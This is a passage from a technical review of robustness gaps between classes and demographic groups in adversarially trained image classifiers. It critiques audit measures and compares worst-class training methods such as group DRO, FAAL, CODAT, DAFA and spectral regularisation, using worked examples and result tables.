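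The intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the models as independent and four research teams produced 11 of the 17.

The two measures have opposite signs largely because the range grows with the scale of the scores and the Gini coefficient does not. The model with the smallest range, 0.111, had an overall score of 0.105. The model with the largest range, 0.435, had an overall score of 0.488, so its range was smaller relative to its score.

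The scores also depend on how confident the model's outputs are. Dividing a network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities changes the probabilities but not the predictions, so every margin stays the same. Shah and colleagues calibrate their scores this way, choosing the constant (2.70) that best matches the ranking of models to their clean accuracy. This adjustment lowers one model's score from 0.488 to 0.304 and raises another's from 0.222 to 0.324, which reverses their order even though neither model has become easier or harder to attack.

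This also casts doubt on the claim that the scores are certified. Li and colleagues present g as a lower bound on the ℓ2 perturbation needed to change a prediction, for any classifier with outputs between 0 and 1. But with softmax, the usual way of converting raw outputs to probabilities, dividing the raw outputs by a small enough constant pushes g close to 1.25 for every correctly classified image, including images with tiny margins. The bound therefore can't hold for every classifier without a further condition on how quickly the outputs change with the input. On the 17 CIFAR-10 models, the average scores stayed below the average perturbation size found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, but this doesn't confirm the bound, because an attack gives only an upper bound on the margin.

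Sampling error matters less for the main pattern. With 1,000 images per class, Shah and colleagues guarantee each class score to within 0.069 and the range to within 0.138, at 95% confidence. Three of the 17 models have ranges below 0.138, so the guarantee can't rule out equal class scores in those models. The bound is very cautious, though, especially for models whose scores are all small.

### What audits cannot show about cause

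Shah and colleagues suggest that the data make cats the least robust class, since cats rank last under many training methods. But all the CIFAR-10 models learned from images of the same ten classes and had some form of robust training, so either could explain the result. Lee and colleagues' substitution experiment provides better evidence because it changed the data and kept the training method the same. Cats became the most robust class when the other classes were vehicles.

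Nanda and colleagues reason similarly about faces, attributing gaps that appear in every network at least partly to the data and gaps that vary between networks partly to the model. They also suspect pre-training, because the five of their six UTKFace networks that were pre-trained on ImageNet showed some bias after one round of training on faces. The sixth, trained from scratch, showed almost none at that point, but its predictions were still close to random, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training. By the end of training, all six networks were less robust on black faces, so pre-training can't be the only cause.

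*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) lists three explanations that researchers have proposed for gaps in robust accuracy between classes or groups: the distribution of features across groups, the difficulty of some classes, and biased representations from pre-training. Any of the three could produce the same audit results.

Groups may also differ in ways unrelated to the attribute being compared. *Review of Demographic Fairness* (2025) points out that comparisons between demographic groups usually assume, without stating it, that the groups are otherwise alike. Age is an obvious concern on UTKFace, because the 0–15 group was more robust and the 40–60 group less so. Suppose robust accuracy is 80% for children and 40% for older adults, whatever their race. A racial group made up of half children and half older adults will have a robust accuracy of 60%, while one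 with a quarter children and three quarters older adults will have 50%. An audit would find a 10-point gap by race even though race had no effect among people of the same age.

Comparing people of the same age would remove this explanation, but the groups' photographs can also differ in lighting, resolution, pose and the accuracy of their labels. An auditor can match groups only on what the dataset records.

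Changing one part of the system and retraining gives more direct evidence of what causes the gap between groups. The kernel-size study varied the patch size in the first layer of its networks. Larger patches generally made every racial group harder to attack, with a much stronger effect for the Black and Indian groups than for the others. Network design therefore affects the size of the gap, but patch size doesn't explain why the gap exists, because the Black group remained the easiest to attack at every patch size.

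## Training methods that target the worst group

Standard adversarial training minimises the average loss, so it protects a weak class only as far as doing so lowers that average. Researchers have proposed many ways to change this. Their results show how much of the gap between groups training can remove, and what the other groups lose as a result.

### Group DRO with an attack inside

The nested objective described earlier asks for the model with the lowest worst-group loss when an attacker perturbs every example. Sagawa and colleagues provide an algorithm for the version without an attacker. It gives each group g a weight q_g, starting with equal weights that add up to 1, and repeats five steps:

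1. Draw a group at random, then a training example from that group.
2. Compute the model's loss ℓ on the example.
3. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η_q ℓ), where η_q sets how quickly the weights react.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Adjust the model to lower its loss on the example, with a step size proportional to the group's weight.

Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the group with the highest average loss at every step, was unstable. They prove that their gradual version converges if the loss is convex, which roughly means it has a single valley. Their bound on the remaining error grows with the number of groups and shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, so with ten times as many groups, the same guarantee requires at least 100 times as many steps. The guarantee doesn't cover neural networks,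 because their losses aren't convex.

Running PGD on each example before step 2 adds an attacker, so that ℓ is the loss under attack. With a batch, the algorithm can use each group's average loss and update all the group weights together. The example below uses invented losses for a batch with three equally weighted groups and η_q = 0.5.

| Group | Clean loss | Loss under attack | New weight, from clean loss | New weight, from loss under attack |
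|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 31.1% | 22.7% |
| B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 36.2% | 29.2% |
| C | 0.4 | 2.0 | 32.7% | 48.1% |

Multiplying group C's old weight of 1/3 by exp(1), the factor from its loss under attack, gives 0.906. The same calculation gives 0.428 for A and 0.550 for B. Dividing each number by their sum, 1.884, gives the last column. The next adjustment to the model counts C's loss about twice as heavily as A's. If the weights had been based on losses without the attack, B would have received the most weight, even though C is the weakest group under attack.

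If the losses never changed, group C would have more than 99% of the weight after ten updates. Normally, C's loss falls as training gives the group more weight, and that weight stops growing once another group has a higher loss.

Group DRO failed at first even without an attacker. Sagawa and colleagues' networks fitted the training images almost perfectly, so every group had little loss left and reweighting the groups had little effect. On CelebA, worst-group test accuracy was 41.1% whether they minimised the average loss or the worst group's loss. They then penalised large parameters much more strongly, which stopped the networks from fitting every image. Worst-group accuracy was then 86.7% with group DRO and 37.8% with the average loss, while average accuracy was 93.5% and 95.8% respectively.

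Giving small groups more weight is less reliable than group DRO. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned both methods on CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 83.3% with weights inversely proportional to group size and 88.9% with group DRO. On a set of sentence pairs, the fixed weights gave 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training, and group DRO gave 77.7%. A rare group isn't necessarily a hard one, and in CIFAR-10, where every class is equally common, weights based on class size would change nothing.

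### Giving weak classes more weight

Most remedies for image classes also raise the weight on weak classes, but differ in how they choose the weights. Fair Robust Learning (FRL), from Xu and colleagues, starts with a network already trained for robustness. It measures each class's error on held-out images and raises the weight of classes whose error exceeds the average by more than a set tolerance. It can also give those classes a larger perturbation budget during training.

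Worst-class adversarial training (WAT) treats training as a game between the network and an opponent that chooses the class weights. After each epoch, WAT uses losses on held-out images to update the class weights. Its update rule, Hedge, multiplies and rescales the weights as group DRO does.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*, argue that preparing for every possible mixture of classes is too pessimistic. Their method, FAAL, limits how far the class weights can differ from equal weights. For each batch, it attacks the images and then finds the weights within that limit that produce the highest loss. A limit of zero gives ordinary adversarial training. The extra calculation lengthens an epoch on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 2.63 minutes with TRADES to 2.69.

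FAAL sets the weights using the highest probability for a wrong class minus the probability for the correct one. This number always lies between −1 and 1, so a few badly misclassified images can't dominate a class's average, as they can with cross-entropy. FAAL still uses cross-entropy to update the network.

*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* measures distance from equal weights differently and obtains a formula for the weights. In its method, CODAT, class k gets the weight

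w_k = (1/K) · ( 1 + √η · (R_k − R̄)/s )

where K is the number of classes, R_k is the class's loss under attack, R̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the class losses, and η sets the limit. Multiplying each loss by its weight and adding up gives R̄ + √η · s, so CODAT minimises the average loss plus a penalty on the spread between classes.

For the three groups above, η = 0.5 gives weights of 8%, 27% and 65%. But η = 1 gives group A a weight of −2%, so training would push A's loss up. This can happen because the formula doesn't require weights to be nonnegative. It gives a negative weight to any class whose loss is more than 1/√η standard deviations below the mean, or about 1.4 standard deviations at η = 0.5. The strongest of ten classes could easily be that far below the mean.

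CODAT also has little data for each estimate. A batch of 128 images contains about 13 from each CIFAR-10 class but only about 1.3 from each CIFAR-100 class, and a given CIFAR-100 class is missing from more than a quarter of the batches. Much of the spread that CODAT penalises on CIFAR-100 must therefore be due to chance. FAAL has the same problem because it also computes its weights from single batches.

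### Changing the attack or the labels

Training can also use different perturbations for different classes. Wei and colleagues' CFA adjusts each class's perturbation budget and robustness penalty during training. According to Lee and colleagues, methods like this regularise the easy classes more strongly than the hard ones.

Lee and colleagues' method, DAFA, is based on their finding that networks mostly mistake cats for similar classes such as dogs. Limiting what the network learns about automobiles should therefore do little to help it classify cats. After 70 epochs of ordinary robust training, DAFA calculates the average probability that the network assigns to each other class when shown images of a given class. For each pair of classes, it then moves some weight from the easier class to the harder one.

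The weight moved from an easier class to a harder one is the average probability the classifier gives the easier class on images of the harder class, multiplied by the average probability it gives the easier class on that class's own images. Suppose cat images get an average probability of 0.2 for dog and 0.02 for automobile, while dog and automobile images get 0.5 and 0.8 for their own classes. Then a weight of 0.1 moves from dogs to cats, and 0.016 moves from automobiles to cats. Every class starts with a weight of 1, so after these two transfers cats would have a weight of 1.116, dogs 0.9 and automobiles 0.984.

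DAFA multiplies both the clean part of a class's loss and its training budget by this weight. A standard budget of 8/255 would become about 8.9/255 for cats and 7.2/255 for dogs. In Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, changing the loss weights helped more than changing the budgets. Worst-class robust accuracy was 21.3% with TRADES, 23.6% after changing only the budgets, 28.1% after changing only the loss weights and 30.5% with both. It makes sense that a larger weight on clean loss helped so much, because clean errors made up more than half of the gap between cats and automobiles in the opening case.

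*TRIX* (Medi, Jung and Keuper, 2025) combines DAFA's weights with different kinds of attack for easy and hard classes. An untargeted attack is designed to change the network's output in any way, while a targeted attack is designed to produce one particular wrong label and is usually weaker. TRIX trains the easy classes against targeted attacks with randomly chosen wrong labels, and the hard classes against untargeted attacks.

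Most of the improvement comes from DAFA. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, mixing the attacks raised worst-class accuracy from 26.8% to 28.2%, DAFA raised it to 36.5%, and the full method raised it to 38.9%. Average accuracy fell from 54.5% to 53.2%. These results give only modest support for the idea behind mixing the attacks, though the idea is reasonable.

Zhao and colleagues adjust the training labels for each class. An ordinary label gives the correct class a probability of 1, while a soft label gives it less and spreads the rest over the other classes. The higher the probability given to the correct class, the more strongly training pushes the network toward that class. They first used a probability of 0.8 for every image, then 0.95 for hard classes and 0.65 for easy ones. Accuracy under PGD rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1% on the two weakest classes, and the average hardly changed.

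Their full method, anti-bias soft label distillation (ABSLD), takes its labels from a larger robust network, the teacher. ABSLD divides the teacher's raw outputs by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a lower temperature gives a sharper label. After each epoch, it lowers the temperature for classes with above-average loss and raises it for the others. Given the losses under attack in the three-group example, Zhao and colleagues' settings would move the temperatures from 1 to 1.08 for A, 1.02 for B and 0.90 for C.

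Zhao and colleagues report that ABSLD overfits less than a method that changes how training treats the images, based on a smaller gap between training and test loss in every class. But they measured cross-entropy loss, and soft labels make a network less confident, which by itself can shrink that gap without shrinking the gap between training and test accuracy.

### Why class weights may fail on new images

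A method that sets weights from training accuracy may strengthen the wrong class. Suppose class A has 60% robust accuracy on training images and 30% on test images, while class B has 55% and 50%. The method will give extra weight to B, although A is much weaker on new images. Extra weight can also help the network memorise a class's training images without much improving its accuracy on new ones.

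Sagawa and colleagues found large differences of this kind without any attack. In a strongly regularised group DRO model for Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test images in the smallest group, but by only 1.0 in the largest.

*Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* found that, under attack, an adversarially trained network's weakest CIFAR-10 class on the training images was not necessarily its weakest on the test images. Fine-tuning the network with FRL or FAAL, which means training it a little further with one of those methods, made the class accuracies on the two sets agree less.

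FRL gets its weights from held-out images, so using separate data evidently doesn't solve the whole problem. But part of the drop in correlation between training and test results may be harmless. If a method makes the classes' accuracies more equal, small random differences can change their order and lower the correlation, even if neither set of accuracies gets worse. The paper's own method kept the correlation higher while also raising the worst class's accuracy, which suggests that this explanation is incomplete.

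That method starts from the confusion matrix under attack, whose largest column sum is the worst-class robust error. The paper bounds this error, with high probability, by

worst-class robust error ≤ ν ‖C‖₂ + a term for the network and the training set

where C is the confusion matrix on attacked training images (counting near-misses as errors) and ν is a constant that depends on the number of classes. The spectral norm ‖C‖₂ is the largest factor by which C can lengthen a vector. The second term shrinks as the smallest class gets more training images, and grows with the size of the network's parameters. The paper proves the bound for a simple feedforward network under an ℓ2 attack, although most of its experiments use convolutional networks and ℓ∞ attacks.

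For ten classes, ν never needs to exceed √10, or about 3.2. The paper reports that a million random confusion matrices never required a value above 1.16, and cites this as evidence that the bound is tight. But random matrices tend to have similar column sums, unlike those of real robust classifiers. Suppose nine classes have a robust error of 30% and the tenth has 80%, with each class's errors spread evenly over the wrong labels. The spectral norm is then 0.38, so ν has to be about 2.1. The bound is loosest when one class is much worse than the others, which is the case that matters here.

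The spectral norm can still be a useful training target. Error counts don't change smoothly with the network's parameters, so the method replaces each count with a smooth loss on the misclassified images. It then weights each kind of mistake, such as labelling a cat as a dog, by how strongly it affects the spectral norm. In the ten-class example, mislabelling an image from the weakest class would count about 2.8 times as much as giving the same wrong label to an image from another class. The method also reweights based on training data, but it weights pairs of classes and doesn't put all the weight on the current worst class.

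In *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025) adapt this method to randomized smoothing. They build the confusion matrix from the smoothed classifier's votes and state their bound using the matrix's largest eigenvalue. The bound can't hold in general, because if a classifier makes mistakes on only one class, the largest eigenvalue is zero however many mistakes it makes. Their algorithm instead uses the largest singular value (the spectral norm), which doesn't have this problem.

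Fine-tuning a CIFAR-10 classifier this way, with a noise level of 0.25, raised the worst class's certified accuracy (the share of images both classified correctly and certified at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25) from 32% to 42%. Certified accuracy across all classes stayed at 60.0%. Jin and colleagues tested only 50 images per class, so the gain is five images. Most of the other changes they measured were between one and four images, nearly always improvements. The method probably helps, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

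### Results before and after

All results in the table use CIFAR-10 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. WRN-34-10 is a much larger network than ResNet-18. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) perturbs the network's parameters as well as the images during training. Zhao and colleagues built ABSLD on RSLAD, an earlier distillation method. Adaptive AutoAttack is a variant of AutoAttack designed to be faster.

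| Method | Starting point | Attack | Average robust accuracy | Worst-class robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRL | TRADES, WRN-34-10 | AutoAttack | 52.5% → 50.0% | 23.2% → 35.4% | Zhang and colleagues |
| FAAL with AWP | TRADES, WRN-34-10 | AutoAttack | 52.5% → 52.5% | 23.2% → 35.4% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Spectral regularisation | TRADES, WRN-34-10 | AutoAttack | 52.5% → 53.5% | 23.2% → 36.3% | *Enhancing Robust Fairness* |
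| WAT | TRADES, ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 49.5% → 46.8% | 24.5% → 30.9% | *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* |
| CODAT | Standard adversarial training, ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 47.0% → 46.6% | 18.8% → 32.3% | *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* |
| ABSLD | RSLAD, ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 51.3% → 50.3% | 25.5% → 31.0% | Zhao and colleagues |
| CFA | TRADES, ResNet-18 | Adaptive AutoAttack | 49.8% → 50.8% | 21.3% → 27.6% | Lee and colleagues |
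| DAFA | TRADES, ResNet-18 | Adaptive AutoAttack | 49.8% → 49.1% | 21.3% → 30.5% | Lee and colleagues |
| TRIX | TRADES, ResNet-18 | Adaptive AutoAttack | 49.7% → 49.1% | 23.1% → 32.7% | Medi and colleagues |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the networks, training schedules and ways of choosing checkpoints differ. The first three start from the same network, but their worst-class results are within one point of each other, which is less than the sampling error of about 1.5 points.

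Every method raised the worst class's robust accuracy, by between 5.5 and 13.5 points, but none closed the gap between that class and the average. The gap fell from 28 points to 14 in the CODAT experiment, and from 29 to 17 with spectral regularisation.

The evidence is weaker on datasets with more classes. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* reports a worst-class accuracy of 1% for TRADES on CIFAR-100 and 4% for its own best version. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so the difference is three images. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the paper's method raised worst-class accuracy from 0% to 4%, or probably two images out of 50. Zhao and colleagues report a more reliable measure, the average accuracy over the worst tenth of CIFAR-100 classes. It rose from 3.7% with RSLAD to 5.6% with ABSLD, which is still very low.

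Relative measures can make such small changes look impressive. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* proposes a "fairness elasticity coefficient", which compares the percentage gain in the worst class with the percentage loss in the average. A score above 1 counts as a good trade-off. On CIFAR-100, CODAT scored 2.81 under AutoAttack, mostly because its worst-class accuracy doubled from 1% to 2%, a gain of one correctly classified image.

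### Whether average robust accuracy has to fall

In a few rows of the table the average stayed the same or rose, but this doesn't show that the worst class can be helped without a trade-off. If the starting network already had the lowest possible average robust error, no other network could beat it on average. A higher average therefore means that the original training left room for improvement, and other changes to the training could have raised the average too.

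AWP is one such change. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a network that had been trained with standard adversarial training and had an average robust accuracy of 52.46%. FAAL alone lowered the average to 50.81%, while FAAL with AWP kept it at 52.47%. When they started from a network already trained with AWP, the average fell from 56.18% to 53.93%. Spectral regularisation shows the same pattern, with an average one point higher than TRADES but 1.5 points lower than TRADES with AWP. Fine-tuning the starting network with AWP and the ordinary average loss for the same number of epochs would separate the effects.

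Weight averaging has a similar effect. CFA averages the network's parameters over the course of training, which may explain why its average accuracy rose. Lee and colleagues found that DAFA reached a comparable average accuracy when they added weight averaging.

The baselines also vary between papers. For standard adversarial training of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues report a worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack of 12.9%, Zhao and colleagues report 16.8%, *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* reports 18.8%, and Wei and colleagues report 20.1% at their selected checkpoint. A method that reached 30% would gain 17 points over the lowest baseline and 10 over the highest. Small differences in architecture may explain some of the variation, but checkpoint selection and training settings probably matter more.

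Other classes can also lose accuracy while the average stays steady. FAAL with AWP kept the average at about 52.5% in the network from standard adversarial training and raised worst-class accuracy from 24.4% to 36.9%. The originally weakest class must have gained at least 12.5 points, so the other nine lost at least 1.4 points each on average. By the same calculation, they lost an average of at least 1.9 points each with DAFA and 2.0 with CODAT. With spectral regularisation of TRADES, which raised the average, they lost at least 0.4 points each on average.

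These figures suggest a real trade-off between classes, at least for networks of this size on the standard training images. The trade-off is fairly favourable, since the weakest class gained nine points or more while each of the other classes lost about two.

Methods that target the worst class have less to gain when the baseline is better. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* also fine-tuned a WRN-28-10 network that other researchers had trained with a million generated images. Before any attempt to help weak classes, the network had 61.0% average robust accuracy and 33.8% on its worst class. One setting of the method raised the worst class to 36.3% without changing the average. A stronger setting raised it to 37.8% but lowered the average by half a point. These improvements were much smaller than the 13 points for the TRADES network, which suggests that some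 of the gains in the table make up for weak training rather than move robustness between classes.

### Demographic groups, unknown groups and small samples

The results in the table are all for image classes, and the papers behind them don't test demographic groups. The methods that adjust weights could use such groups directly, by replacing each class's loss with a group's loss. DAFA would need more changes, because it relies on how often the network predicts one class for another, and a hair-colour classifier doesn't predict whether someone is a man or a woman.

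Raising robust accuracy on the weakest class won't necessarily raise it on the weakest group within that class. Suppose 5% of the blond people in a dataset are men. If robust accuracy rises from 50% to 60% on blond women and doesn't change on blond men, robust accuracy for the whole class rises by 9.5 percentage points. This would count as a success for a method that uses only class accuracy.

Group DRO has worked on groups defined partly by a demographic attribute. Sagawa and colleagues used it on CelebA groups that combine hair colour and sex, but they didn't attack the images. Chiu and Ma combined group DRO with adversarial training on Waterbirds and CelebA. Their work is the closest to a direct test, but some of the averages they report are impossible, as described earlier, so the experiment needs repeating.

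None of these methods can measure which group is worst when nobody has recorded the groups. Sagawa and colleagues report that group DRO can still work when the groups are imperfectly specified, but this was again tested without an attack. Focusing on the examples with the highest loss doesn't solve the problem either. Zhai and colleagues' result implies that the error on the worst fraction of examples depends only on the average error, so reducing the error on that fraction need not help any particular group of people.

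Even with correct labels, a small group of training examples may not represent the people or objects it was drawn from. The nested objective treats each group's training examples as the whole group, so it doesn't protect against a mix of poses or lighting within a group that differs from the training data.

Sagawa and colleagues partly address this by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss before choosing the worst group, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant. With C = 2, the best value in their Waterbirds validation, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Training therefore puts more emphasis on fitting the smaller group, whose accuracy is expected to drop more on new images. Worst-group clean accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while the average fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

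The adjustment does nothing when the groups are equally large, because it adds the same amount to every group's loss. So it can't correct the differences between training and test accuracy in CIFAR-10, where every class has 5,000 training images. It could be more useful for demographic groups of very different sizes. However, robust accuracy may drop more between training and test images than clean accuracy does, so C would need to be tuned again under attack. That would require enough held-out images from the smallest group to measure its robust accuracy reliably.
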